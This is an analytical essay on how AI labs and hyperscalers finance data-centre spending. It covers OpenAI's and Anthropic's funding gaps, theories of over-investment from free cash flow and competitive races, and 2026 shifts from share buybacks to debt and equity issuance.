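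OpenAI might be able to shrink the gap by cutting back, but HSBC's analysts called the flexibility of its commitments an "unknown parameter", according to PYMNTS's *HSBC Says OpenAI Could Need $207 Billion of New Financing*. The $278 billion is also only what OpenAI itself must find. Stan notes that OpenAI's partners finance much of the construction, and some of them need outside capital too. Oracle, for example, plans to raise about $40 billion by borrowing and selling shares. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that if its suppliers lose access to financing, the capacity it has ordered may arrive late, cost more or never arrive.

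### Why the bill keeps growing

Developers have made each generation of models better partly by using more computing power to train it. According to Epoch AI, the computing power used to train leading language models has grown four- to fivefold a year. Labs also need machines for research and for answering users' requests, and they need more as they gain customers.

OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so its computing power grew faster, roughly quadrupling each year. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so quadrupling computing power in a year roughly triples its cost (4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1). OpenAI's spending fits this estimate well. It reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified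 that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026.

No company can triple its spending for long unless revenue or funding grows as fast. But the labs still have room to grow without the whole world having to build at that pace, because they use less of the world's AI computing power than many people assume. Epoch AI's tentative estimates for the end of 2025 are:

- OpenAI used about 10–15% of the computing power in operation.
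- OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20%.
- The five labs with the most computing power, which also include xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half.

Smaller AI developers, recommendation systems and other uses took up the rest. A lab can therefore expand by outbidding other tenants for machines that already exist or somebody would have built anyway. The lab has to pay rent, but nobody has to raise extra money for construction. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause of a rise of about 30% in the hourly rental price of AI chips in the first months of 2026.

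The two labs cannot outgrow the world's supply of computing power indefinitely. If they start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples, their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world total. Epoch AI calculates that for the labs to keep quadrupling, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

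The same estimates count against the strongest version of the view. If others use more than half of the computing power, the failure of one lab would not leave every data centre idle. The risk is greater for data centres planned for 2028 and later, because the labs account for a growing part of new demand.

### Ten times what?

Whether the labs need ten times what established firms can supply depends on how one measures need and supply. A narrow measure of need is OpenAI's forecast shortfall of $278 billion, or about $56 billion a year. A broad measure is the total that OpenAI and Anthropic plan to pay for computing, without subtracting revenue. That is $856 billion for OpenAI and nearly $900 billion for Anthropic, or about $1.76 trillion together. Spread over five years, that would be about $350 billion a year. This annual figure is too high because some contracts last longer, such as Anthropic's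 with Microsoft, which runs until 2033.

There are three ways to measure what established firms can supply.

Amazon's $50 billion for OpenAI is the largest investment an established firm has made in a lab so far. Amazon also bought $8 billion of convertible notes from Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 and has an option to invest up to $5 billion more, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Those two investments total $58 billion. A more generous count adds Nvidia's $30 billion for OpenAI, the $15 billion that Microsoft and Nvidia announced for Anthropic, and the whole $26 billion private sale, for a total of $129 billion. The larger total includes buyers that are not established firms, but leaves out Microsoft's older stake in OpenAI and Google's earlier purchases of Anthropic shares.

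Bahure expected the five hyperscalers to spend about $646 billion on capex in 2026, roughly equal to their operating cash flow, which would leave them with about zero free cash flow.

**Their whole operating cash flow.** By the same estimate, this is about $646 billion a year.

| What established firms can supply | OpenAI's shortfall as a multiple | Both labs' computing bill as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
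| Invested so far, Amazon only ($58 billion) | 4.8 | 30 |
| Invested so far, generous count ($129 billion) | 2.2 | 14 |
| Free cash flow (about zero) | No meaningful multiple | No meaningful multiple |
| Operating cash flow ($646 billion a year) | 0.09 | 0.5 |

The claim holds if the labs' need means their whole computing bill and we compare it with what established firms have invested so far. It would fail on that comparison only if those firms had invested more than about $176 billion. But customers will pay part of the bill, and the claim fails if need means only the shortfall OpenAI expects after counting revenue. Past investment is also a weak guide to what firms can afford. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic over three years and then agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI in one round.

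Measured against free cash flow, the claim of a more than tenfold gap is true but means little, because free cash flow is close to zero. It is also misleading. Amazon's free cash flow is low partly because Amazon builds data centres that it rents to Anthropic, so it has already supplied a large part of what the lab needs. Adding the labs' rent to the hyperscalers' capex counts many of the same buildings twice.

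The claim is wrong by a wide margin when supply is measured by the hyperscalers' operating cash flow. For it to hold, the labs would have to need about $6.5 trillion a year, around 6% of the world's economic output. They could reach that level only if spending followed a path that Epoch AI thinks would require dramatic economic growth. On that path, total AI capex would double every year from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, about 12 times the hyperscalers' operating cash flow in 2026.

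All three tests support a more modest claim. The two labs' planned bills could take up to half of the operating cash flow of five of the world's largest companies, which already spend nearly all of it. Established firms could cover OpenAI's $56 billion a year by building a little less, but they couldn't cover both labs' bills without large payments from customers or outside capital.

### Whether revenue can replace outside money

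A lab can depend on investors for years even if its revenue is growing faster than its costs, which is the usual reason given for thinking the labs won't need investors for long. For example, a lab might have revenue of $40 billion and costs of $60 billion in its first year, a healthier position than OpenAI's, with costs then growing by 60% a year. The table shows how much it must raise at different rates of revenue growth, in billions of dollars.

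| Revenue growth per year | Shortfall in year 1 | Shortfall in year 5 | Total shortfall over five years | First year without a shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | None | 36 | Year 3 |
| 70% | 20 | 59 | 194 | Year 8 |
| 60% | 20 | 131 | 316 | Never |
| 40% | 20 | 240 | 511 | Never |

When revenue doubles every year, the lab needs $36 billion and then pays its own way. At 70%, revenue still grows faster than costs, but the shortfall gets bigger every year until the sixth, because a small difference in growth rates takes a long time to close a gap between large numbers. The time it takes for revenue to catch up is:

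years = log(costs ÷ revenue) ÷ log(revenue growth factor ÷ cost growth factor)

If a lab's spending starts at 1.5 times its revenue and grows 60% a year while revenue grows 70%, revenue catches up with spending after log(1.5) ÷ log(1.7 ÷ 1.6), or about 6.7 years. If revenue grows 60% a year instead, the lab must raise more than $120 billion extra in its first five years. Nobody can forecast a lab's growth that accurately, so any estimate of its funding gap is very uncertain.

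OpenAI's recent results resemble the 70% case, in which losses shrink relative to revenue but grow in dollars. Its costs, calculated as revenue plus adjusted loss, rose 24%, from $16.8 billion in the second quarter to $20.9 billion in the third, while revenue rose 49%. If both rates continued, revenue would grow about fivefold in a year, and OpenAI would stop losing money in the fourth quarter of 2027, after further losses of about $29 billion. But OpenAI expects much slower growth and a much larger shortfall.

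Anthropic offers better evidence for the reply. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used only about $10 billion of its investors' money. It took in 67 cents for every dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025 and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026, so customers were paying for its growth, at least in those months.

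Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from nearly 150% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and its revenue per dollar of computing fell. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown partly to stronger competition from OpenAI and expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. Annualised revenue rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October, but three months at that rate would produce about the same growth as in the third quarter. Anthropic told investors that it expects its growth rate "to decline over time". Meta, one of its largest customers, wants to use Anthropic's models less as it develops its own.

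A slowdown would hurt a lab more than the table indicates, because the table covers only the case where the lab can raise the money and carry on. If investors refuse, the lab has to cut costs, but Anthropic cannot cancel $441 billion of its commitments. Its cash reserve and the November share sales come to at most $238 billion, a little over half of that. Anthropic is trying to reduce the mismatch by offering business customers lower prices for multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

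Investors' willingness to keep funding the labs also depends on future revenue. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify its May valuation of $965 billion, and its shares now trade at a much higher valuation. With the $350 billion that OpenAI forecasts, the two labs' combined revenue would have to be about $700 billion to $800 billion a year. In autumn 2026, their annualised revenue was about $130 billion.

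## The view that a firm's own money does not prevent over-investment

Established firms may build too much even if they can pay for the whole boom themselves. Some economists think spare cash makes this more likely, because managers can spend it without asking anyone outside the firm. Others think competition leads firms to build too much in total, even if each acts sensibly, because they are all pursuing the same prize.

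### Why spare cash invites waste

In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, Jensen (1986) argued that managers tend to expand a company beyond the size that is best for its shareholders. A bigger company gives them more power, and their pay tends to rise with sales. A firm that rewards middle managers with promotions also has to keep growing to create posts for them. In *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, Stulz (2025) calls Jensen's work on such conflicts between managers and shareholders the cornerstone of modern corporate finance.

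A manager who wants to expand with outside capital has to persuade investors, who may refuse or ask a high price. A manager who uses last year's profits avoids that check. Suppose the firm's cost of capital, the return shareholders could earn elsewhere at similar risk, is 8% a year. The firm spends $10 billion on a project that will earn 4%, or $400 million, a year indefinitely. Investors who want 8% would value that project at only $5 billion. The firm has therefore lost half the value of its investment, although its accounts show a profit every year.

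Jensen expected more waste in new activities and in businesses with unusually high profits, because competition limits it less there. The established firms fit both descriptions because they spend near-monopoly profits on a new technology.

Jensen defined free cash flow differently from accountants, as the cash left after a firm has paid for every project that earns at least its cost of capital. A firm with $100 billion of operating cash flow and only $60 billion of good projects has $40 billion of free cash flow in his sense. If it spends the whole $100 billion on data centres, its accounts show free cash flow of zero, but it has spent $40 billion on bad projects. The hyperscalers' low free cash flow therefore can't show whether they have avoided over-investment.

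Jensen's remedy was debt. A firm that borrows to buy back its own shares has to pay interest every year, which leaves its managers less cash to waste, and lenders can take it to court if it fails to pay. This works only if the firm hands the borrowed money to shareholders. A firm that sells bonds to build more data centres gives its managers more to spend, although bond buyers can judge the plan before they lend.

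Jensen made an exception for fast-growing firms that have very profitable projects and no spare cash. They must keep going back to investors, who assess the managers and their plans each time. OpenAI and Anthropic resemble these firms in needing outside capital, so by his reasoning they face a check that Alphabet and Meta avoided while their own cash was enough.

### What oil companies and lawsuit winners did

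Jensen's main example was the oil industry. The price of crude oil rose tenfold from 1973 to the late 1970s, and by 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion, or 28% of the total for the 200 firms in a business magazine's survey. Consumption was falling and the industry had excess capacity, but the companies kept spending heavily on exploration. Each dollar spent finding and recovering oil yielded reserves worth somewhere from under 60 cents to 90 cents, according to estimates Jensen cites. The companies also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought a maker of office equipment.

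Investors seem to have noticed the over-investment. John McConnell and Chris Muscarella, whose work Jensen cites, found that between 1975 and 1981 oil companies' share prices tended to fall when the companies announced more exploration spending and to rise when they announced cuts. But industrial firms' share prices moved the other way, so investors did not generally regard capital expenditure as waste. The oil industry also needed to shrink, whereas AI sales are growing quickly.

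Owen Lamont's *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997) tested more directly whether a firm's spending follows its cash. When oil prices fell by about half in 1986, oil companies had less money, but the prospects of many of their other businesses had not changed. Lamont found that the companies cut investment in those businesses significantly compared with the industry median, mostly in units that the rest of the company had been subsidising the year before.

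This shows that a business unit's budget can depend on how much cash its parent has, regardless of the unit's own prospects. It doesn't show whether the companies overspent in 1985, as Jensen would expect, or dropped good projects in 1986 because outside money was too expensive. The cuts were concentrated in subsidised units, which makes overspending more plausible. The result also suggests that a fall in advertising revenue could reduce data-centre construction at Meta or Alphabet even if demand for AI held up.

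In *What Do Firms Do with Cash Windfalls?* (1994), Olivier Blanchard, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer studied 11 firms that had won or settled lawsuits. A payment for an old dispute gives a firm cash without giving it any better projects. These firms had poor investment opportunities, so managers acting for shareholders should have paid most of the money out. Instead, the managers mostly kept it in the firm or spent it on acquisitions, many of which failed. Blanchard and his colleagues concluded that the managers wanted to keep their firms independent and themselves in charge.

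Eleven firms are a small sample, and the established firms are much better businesses than those eleven. Their cash is not a windfall either, since part of the growth in cloud revenue comes from AI. Both studies show that managers don't treat cash in hand like money they would have to raise. Neither measures how much of the AI spending is wasteful.

### Cancelling a buyback compared with selling shares

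Shareholders would have received the money that a firm keeps by cancelling a buyback, though people often describe it as the firm's own. Suppose a firm is worth $1 trillion, including $50 billion of cash for a planned buyback, and has 10 billion shares worth $100 each. It could cancel the buyback and spend the cash on a data centre. Or it could go ahead with the buyback and pay for the data centre by selling $50 billion of new shares at the same price.

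| | Cancel the buyback | Buy back shares, then sell new ones |
|---|---|---|
| Cash paid to shareholders | None | $50 billion |
| Cash collected from shareholders | None | $50 billion |
| Shares at the end | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Value per share if the data centre is worth $50 billion | $100 | $100 |
| Value per share if the data centre is worth $30 billion | $98 | $98 |

Whether a firm funds a data centre by cutting payouts to shareholders or by asking them for new money, shareholders as a group end up with the same cash, the same number of shares and the same loss if the data centre does poorly. Jensen predicted that either step would lower the firm's share price unless the firm had profitable projects that it could not otherwise fund.

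UBS's figures imply that hyperscalers have moved 60% of their cash flow into capex from other uses. If their cash flow is about $646 billion in 2026, as Bahure estimated, the shift comes to almost $390 billion that year, nearly five times what Anthropic's record offering raised.

A share sale still differs in a way that matters for over-investment, because it needs willing buyers. If too few people choose to buy the new shares, the firm can't build. When a board cancels a buyback to fund a data centre, the shareholders have no vote on the plan. They can sell their shares, but only at a price that already reflects what other investors think of it.

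Investors also set a price on new shares. If they dislike the plan and will pay only $80 a share, the firm in the example must sell 625 million shares instead of 500 million to raise $50 billion. The shareholders who stayed through the buyback would own 93.8% of the company instead of 95%. Managers get no such signal when they cancel a buyback, so the money can look free. On the other hand, if the firm's shares are overpriced, cancelling the buyback keeps it from overpaying for them.

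A firm that sells shares to the public must also publish a prospectus. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed contracts that the company cannot cancel and the risk that its suppliers might lose their financing. A listed firm that cancels a buyback to fund spending already publishes regular accounts, but it doesn't have to make a new case for the spending beforehand.

### How rational rivals can build too much

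Jensen's theory depends on managers putting their own interests first, but in a race, firms can over-invest even if every manager works faithfully for the shareholders.

A standard model from contest theory shows how. Several equal firms compete for one prize worth V, such as the future profits of the leading AI company. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of everybody's total spending, and none of them gets its money back. If a firm spends x and all the firms together spend X, its expected profit is:

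V × (x ÷ X) − x

Each firm raises its spending until another dollar would add less than a dollar to its expected winnings. With the other firms' spending held fixed, that happens when V × (X − x) ÷ X² = 1. If all n firms are alike, X = n × x, and the solution is:

spending per firm = V × (n − 1) ÷ n²

total spending = V × (n − 1) ÷ n

With four firms and a prize of $1 trillion, each firm spends $187.5 billion, for a total of $750 billion. One firm wins the prize and the other three lose everything they spent. The table shows, in billions of dollars, how this changes with the number of firms, and what happens if they spend the same amounts but the prize turns out to be worth half as much.

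| Firms | Spending per firm | Total spending | Expected profit per firm | Combined result if the prize is worth only $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 500 | 250 | 0 |
| 4 | 187.5 | 750 | 62.5 | −250 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 10 | −400 |

If all four firms spent half as much, each would still have a one-in-four chance of winning, and its expected profit would rise from $62.5 billion to about $156 billion. But an agreement to do this would be hard to keep. If the other three stuck to it, the fourth could raise its spending to about $249 billion, which would give it a 47% chance of winning and an expected profit of about $221 billion.

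These formulas do not include the source of the money, so a firm that spends $187.5 billion of its own cash has the same incentives as one that sells shares to raise it. Borrowing could worsen over-investment, because a firm that can default passes part of its loss to lenders and may therefore take bigger risks.

The model leaves out that real AI companies are not equal, that the losers keep their data centres, and that several firms may do well at once. The prize in the model is also fixed, so extra spending only changes who wins it. In reality, more computing power can lead to better AI models and more customers, in which case some of the $750 billion would be worth spending even without rivals.

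### Rungcharoenkitkul's model of the AI race

Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul's *The AI investment race* (2026) models this contest more fully for the AI industry. In the model, firms compete for a few dominant positions that bring in most of the market's revenue. A firm that builds more improves its own chances at the others' expense, but it ignores their loss when deciding how much to spend. Together, the firms therefore invest more than the benefits to society justify.

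Firms also commit their own money early, before anybody knows how productive the technology will be, because building first gives them a head start. Suppose a data centre costs $100 billion and will be worth either $160 billion or $60 billion, with equal odds. A firm that builds now can expect to gain $10 billion on average. If it could wait a year and build only after good news, it could expect to gain $30 billion, so a firm without rivals would wait. A firm that expects a rival to take the market in the meantime builds now and accepts an even chance of losing $40 billion. If every firm reasons this way, they will all have spent the money before any bad news arrives.

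Many firms in the model pay for part of this investment with debt, or with money from partners that hold stakes in each other. If revenue disappoints, a firm with debts may have to sell its equipment. AI hardware is specialised, so the likeliest buyers are other AI companies, which have just had the same bad news. Lenders may therefore recover little from assets that only one industry can use, a problem for which Rungcharoenkitkul cites a 1992 paper by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny.

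Debt can increase the loss on the data centre in the example. After bad news, the data centre is worth $60 billion to a firm that keeps it running. A firm that paid in cash has lost $40 billion and carries on. A firm that borrowed $80 billion owes more than the data centre is worth. If its lenders seize the building and can sell it for only $40 billion, they lose $40 billion and the shareholders lose the $20 billion they put in, for a total of $60 billion. Some of the extra $20 billion may be a gain for the buyer.

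The last part of the model is a network of financial links between companies. If a lab fails, for example, a chip maker that owns part of it loses both an investment and a customer. The failure spreads more easily when a few companies hold most of the links.

Rungcharoenkitkul sets the model's numbers using company accounts and published deals, and finds that firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. This rises to about three times where demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract few extra purchases. Over-investment is likely greater in that case because extra capacity brings the industry little new revenue and mostly takes customers from competitors. Larger booms end in deeper busts, and only a strong rise in productivity from AI can sustain the boom.

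If firms invest 1.5 times the efficient amount, a third of their investment is excess, and if they invest three times that amount, two thirds is. If those proportions applied to the $700 billion that the four established firms expect to spend in 2026, the excess would be about $230 billion in the first case and $470 billion in the second. These figures are only illustrative, because some of the spending is unrelated to AI and the model covers a whole investment cycle rather than a single year.

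BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) uses the same model to compare different amounts of total AI capex from 2025 to 2030. In the model, the industry's surplus, defined as revenue minus capex and debt payments, shrinks as firms commit more capex. It can become negative if productivity is 50% lower than expected and some financing between companies collapses. BIS adds that shortages of chips and electricity may worsen over-investment, because firms sign long contracts to secure future supply and are still bound by them if demand is lower than expected.

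These results depend on the assumption that a few firms will take most of the market. The cloud business doesn't look like that so far, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google each earn more than $30 billion a quarter from it. But BIS suggests that firms may be racing because they believe only a few will dominate. If that belief is wrong, winning will earn them less than they expected, and they will still have spent the money. The figure of 1.5 is best read as an estimate of how much a race could add to investment, because nobody has measured the efficient amount directly.

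### How much comfort a firm's own cash gives

A firm that builds with its own cash can stop without defaulting. Aldasoro and colleagues expected AI companies to rely more on debt, but in January 2026 they still wrote that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate". Rungcharoenkitkul's results partly support this view, because losses from forced sales grow with debt. Paying in cash makes a bust less severe but does little to prevent the over-investment that leads to one.

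When a firm stops investing, its suppliers may fare worse than it does. BIS points out that the contractors who design and build data centres have fairly weak finances, and that many borrowers in the supply chain would struggle to replace lost revenue and pay their debts if hyperscalers cut back. A hyperscaler with no debt could therefore cause defaults elsewhere by making a sensible decision to build less.

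It may also choose to carry on. Suppose one of the four firms in the contest has already spent $150 billion of its planned $187.5 billion when it learns that the prize is worth only $500 billion. Its one-in-four chance is now worth $125 billion, so it would not have made the full investment if it had known this at the start. But if stopping means losing that chance, it is better off spending the last $37.5 billion. A lender might refuse to provide that money, but a firm with enough cash can finish without one. The firm may also want to protect its existing business, a motive Harding compared to insurance.

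Jensen's argument works only if outside investors judge projects well, and during a boom they may be as optimistic as a firm's managers. Investors wanted several times as many Anthropic shares as were on offer in November 2026. Their enthusiasm may prove right, but it shows that a firm with a very expensive plan can easily raise outside money. Aldasoro and colleagues also found that share prices were far higher than prices in the debt market implied, so investors in the two markets did not agree about AI's prospects. A firm's managers may know more about the technology than either group of investors, in which case spare cash lets them build something useful that outsiders would have wrongly rejected.

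A race can also produce useful infrastructure even if most of the firms in it lose money. In the four-firm contest, the three losers would still own $562.5 billion worth of data centres. If the losers rented these out cheaply, customers would get computing power for less than it cost to provide, much as users of railways and fibre-optic cables did after earlier booms.

Rungcharoenkitkul's estimate already allows for some of this benefit, because it compares investment with the amount that would be best for society, not the amount most profitable for the builders. Investment 50% above that level costs more than it is worth, even after counting what customers gain. AI equipment also loses value quickly, so someone who buys a failed data centre five years later may get a good building and power supply but chips no longer worth running.

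## Whether established firms' cash still covers their AI spending

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more on capex than their operations generated in cash. Of the four established firms, only Microsoft had positive free cash flow. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four firms together had free cash flow of $209.1 billion over the twelve months to September 2025. A year later, the figure had fallen to $62.4 billion.

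### The trend that pointed to a shortfall

Epoch AI had projected in the first half of 2026 that this was about to happen. It took the five hyperscalers' operating cash flow and cash capex from their US securities filings and fitted a constant growth rate to each. The data ran from the second quarter of 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow was growing by about 23% a year and capex by about 70%.

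The share of cash flow that goes to capex therefore grows each year by a factor of:

1.70 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 1.38

The table starts from operating cash flow of 100. If the share is 65% in one year, it rises to about 90% the next year and 124% the year after.

| Year | Operating cash flow | Capex | Capex as a share of cash flow | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 65 | 65% | 35 |
| 2 | 123 | 110.5 | 90% | 12.5 |
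| 3 | 151.3 | 187.9 | 124% | −36.6 |

In two years, the firms go from keeping a third of their operating cash flow to running a large deficit, even though that cash flow grows by half. Extending Epoch AI's trend lines backward from where they cross in the third quarter of 2026 puts capital expenditure at about 35% of operating cash flow in mid-2023, 48% in mid-2024 and 67% in mid-2025.

The crossing date is approximate. Starting the fit for operating cash flow as early as the first quarter of 2022 can move the date to anywhere between the second and fourth quarters of 2026. Amazon collects much of its cash at the end of the year, and adjusting for this seasonal pattern delays the crossing by about a quarter. The calculation also leaves out leases.

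The largest limitation is that Epoch AI did not try to model how capex affects operating cash flow. Firms build data centres to earn money from them, so a jump in capex should eventually raise operating cash flow. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects revenue at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, according to Amazon (2026). That would take annual revenue from $184 billion to about $360 billion. AWS's operating margin was about 39% in the third quarter, and at that margin it would earn roughly $68 billion a year more than it does now. This would more than cover Amazon's present shortfall if its capex stopped rising, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027.

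### What the firms reported

| Firm | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 ($bn) | When Epoch AI's trend lines cross |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −33.5 | Mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | −9.1 | First quarter of 2027 |
| Meta | −2.1 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | +18.6 | Third quarter of 2028 |
| Total | −26.1 | |

The free cash flow figures come from 王, who warns that the firms do not all define the term the same way. Epoch AI's date for the whole group was about right. Including Oracle, whose capex already exceeded its operating cash flow when Epoch AI did its analysis, would lower the total further. Free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta turned negative earlier than their own trends implied, although one negative quarter is weaker evidence than a trend.

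Amazon has the largest shortfall. On its October earnings call, it reported capex of $75.9 billion for the quarter, which implies that operations brought in only about $42 billion. A full year is a fairer test because Amazon's holiday season is so strong. Over the twelve months to September, its operating cash flow was $168.3 billion and its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion, so it spent about $211 billion on capex, net of equipment sales and incentives. Operating cash flow covered 80% of that. In the previous twelve months, it covered all capex and left a surplus of $14.8 billion.

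Amazon spent $128 billion on capex in 2025 and has also raised its 2026 plan, from $200 billion in February to $220 billion in July, as D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. The total includes robots and satellites, so some of it has little to do with AI.

Alphabet's capex has grown even faster, from $24.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $51.4 billion a year later. Its operating cash flow fell by 13% to $42.3 billion over the same period, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Free cash flow was negative for the second quarter in a row, but still totaled $19.7 billion over twelve months.

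Meta's operating cash flow for the quarter, about $32.8 billion, nearly covered its capex of $34.9 billion. In the same quarter a year earlier, it had free cash flow of about $10.6 billion. Meta expects capex of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026 and had spent $85.8 billion by the end of September, which leaves $49 billion to $59 billion for the last three months. Its operating cash flow would have to rise by at least half in one quarter to cover that.

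Microsoft's surplus is partly due to its use of finance leases. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, notes that Microsoft relies on them more than the other hyperscalers do. Microsoft's reported capex of $45.2 billion includes these leases, but its free cash flow mostly excludes them.

### How much of the shortfall was temporary

Alphabet paid the European Union a $5.2 billion fine unrelated to AI during the quarter. Without the fine, free cash flow would have been about minus $3.9 billion, and capex would have been 108% of operating cash flow instead of 121%.

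Alphabet also put $3.2 billion into inventory. Rijo found that its stock of unsold goods rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026. Much of this is probably AI hardware, because Alphabet has begun to sell complete systems built around its own AI chips and told investors that the build-up supported those sales. Alphabet gets the cash back if customers buy the systems, but until then the money is tied up in AI, and Alphabet will have to keep spending on inventory for as long as the business grows.

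Customers also owed Alphabet more, and it paid more tax. Together with the fine and the inventory, such changes used $17.4 billion of cash in the quarter, whereas a year earlier they had added $3.8 billion. Without that $21.2 billion swing, Alphabet's free cash flow would have been about $12 billion. Its operating income rose by 30%, so the fall in operating cash flow does not mean that its advertising and cloud businesses earned less.

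Alphabet will find it harder to cover its spending from operating cash flow in the last quarter of 2026. Its plan for the year leaves $63 billion to $73 billion to be spent in those three months. Its operating cash flow grew by 13% in the first nine months. If it grows at that rate in the fourth quarter, from about $52 billion a year earlier, it will reach $59 billion, which is $4 billion to $14 billion less than the planned spending, even without another fine.

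Meta recorded $9.9 billion of legal costs, which cut its operating profit but may have had little effect on cash in the quarter, because a company can record such a cost long before it pays. Microsoft, by contrast, spent less than the roughly $50 billion it had planned because suppliers delivered some computing capacity late. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reported that Microsoft expects capex of more than $50 billion in the next quarter.

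A generous adjustment adds back Alphabet's fine and assumes that Meta paid all its legal costs within the quarter. If Microsoft had also spent the missing $4.8 billion in cash, the four firms' combined free cash flow would have been:

−26.1 + 5.2 + 9.9 − 4.8 = −$15.8 billion

They would still have been short. Amazon accounts for all of the remaining deficit and has no comparable excuse. It moved its Prime Day sale from the third quarter to the second in most large countries, which probably hurt the quarter's cash flow but did not affect the twelve-month total. Amazon says the rise in its capex over those twelve months "primarily reflects investments in artificial intelligence".

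### From buying back shares to selling them

Amazon stopped buying back shares long before it ran out of cash. Its last purchases were in the second quarter of 2022, according to *AI-Spending War and AI-Debt Pile-Up Could Squeeze Share Buybacks* (Richter, 2025). Alphabet kept buying back shares for much longer. The table shows figures in billions of dollars from Alphabet's 2025 annual report, its 2026 half-year filing and Rijo's figures for the third quarter.

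| Period | Operating cash flow | Capex | Capex as a share of cash flow | Buybacks | Debt issued | Shares sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 101.7 | 32.3 | 32% | 61.5 | 10.8 | 0 |
| 2024 | 125.3 | 52.5 | 42% | 62.2 | 13.6 | 0 |
| 2025 | 164.7 | 91.4 | 56% | 45.7 | 64.6 | 0 |
| January–September 2026 | 127.1 | 132.0 | 104% | 0 | 84.9 | 62.0 |

Alphabet borrowed to build before it stopped buying back its own shares, which is not quite the order that the idea of budget reallocation suggests. In 2025 it issued $64.6 billion of debt, half of which went to repay older debt, even though its operating cash flow exceeded its capex by $73 billion. It spent most of that surplus on buybacks, dividends and taxes on employees' shares. It stopped the buybacks only in 2026, and within six months it was selling shares.

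In the first half of 2025, Alphabet spent $28.3 billion buying back its own shares. In the first half of 2026, it bought back none and raised $49.6 billion by selling shares, with $30.5 billion from common shares and $19.1 billion from preferred shares that will later convert into common shares, according to Alphabet (2026). Net of buybacks, Alphabet received $78 billion more from shareholders than in the same period a year earlier.

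Most of this money came from a share sale that Alphabet announced in June at $80 billion and raised to $84.75 billion a day later. FactSet calls it the largest share issue ever by an already listed company. About $44.75 billion was for general purposes such as AI capex, and $10 billion of that came from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. Alphabet is selling the other $40 billion gradually, mainly to cover the taxes it owes when employees receive shares. It used to pay those taxes from its own cash, so this part of the sale also frees cash for data centres.

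Selling shares looks more expensive than borrowing. Bank of America puts these firms' cost of debt at about 5% after tax and their cost of equity at more than 11%, according to 许 in *AI狂飙背后的“债务黑洞”*. FactSet suggests two reasons for selling shares anyway. New shares preserve a firm's capacity to borrow at good rates, and Alphabet could raise the money before Anthropic and OpenAI asked the same investors for tens of billions of dollars.

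Alphabet raised far more than it needed to cover a shortfall. In the first nine months of 2026, its capex exceeded its operating cash flow by less than $5 billion, yet it raised about $147 billion. In the first half of the year it spent $33.7 billion on acquisitions and $22.1 billion on stakes in unlisted companies, and added $25.2 billion to its cash. At the end of June it held about $242 billion in cash and marketable securities, including $80 billion of SpaceX shares that it was not yet free to sell. Alphabet could have paid for every data centre it built in those nine months without raising money from investors, but it would have entered 2027 with much less in reserve.

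The same shift is happening across the industry. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) cited S&P Global Market Intelligence data showing that the five hyperscalers had raised $255.34 billion in debt and equity by June, more than twice the total for all of 2025. By the end of August, S&P Global's total was above $400 billion, but that count also includes SpaceX, whose share offering was expected to raise at least $85 billion and may account for more than half of the increase.

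Bonds make up most of what the cloud companies raise. S&P counted nearly $300 billion in the first three quarters of 2026 and expected more than $400 billion for the year. Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds in July, issued its first bonds in British pounds in September, and then announced it would borrow up to $80 billion against the hardware it buys. Oracle raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity in the year to May 2026. Microsoft is the exception, with free cash flow in the latest quarter almost twice the $10.2 billion it returned to shareholders.

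### How much is still the firms' own money

FactSet calculated that growth in the hyperscalers' debt equaled 9% of their capex in the 2024 financial year and 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026. Capex was about $490 billion in the later period, and FactSet's growth rates imply about $225 billion in the 2024 financial year. These figures give the following rough split in billions of dollars.

| | 2024 financial year | Twelve months to mid-2026 | Increase |
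|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | 225 | 490 | 265 |
| New debt | 20 | 157 | 137 |
| Capex minus new debt | 205 | 333 | 128 |

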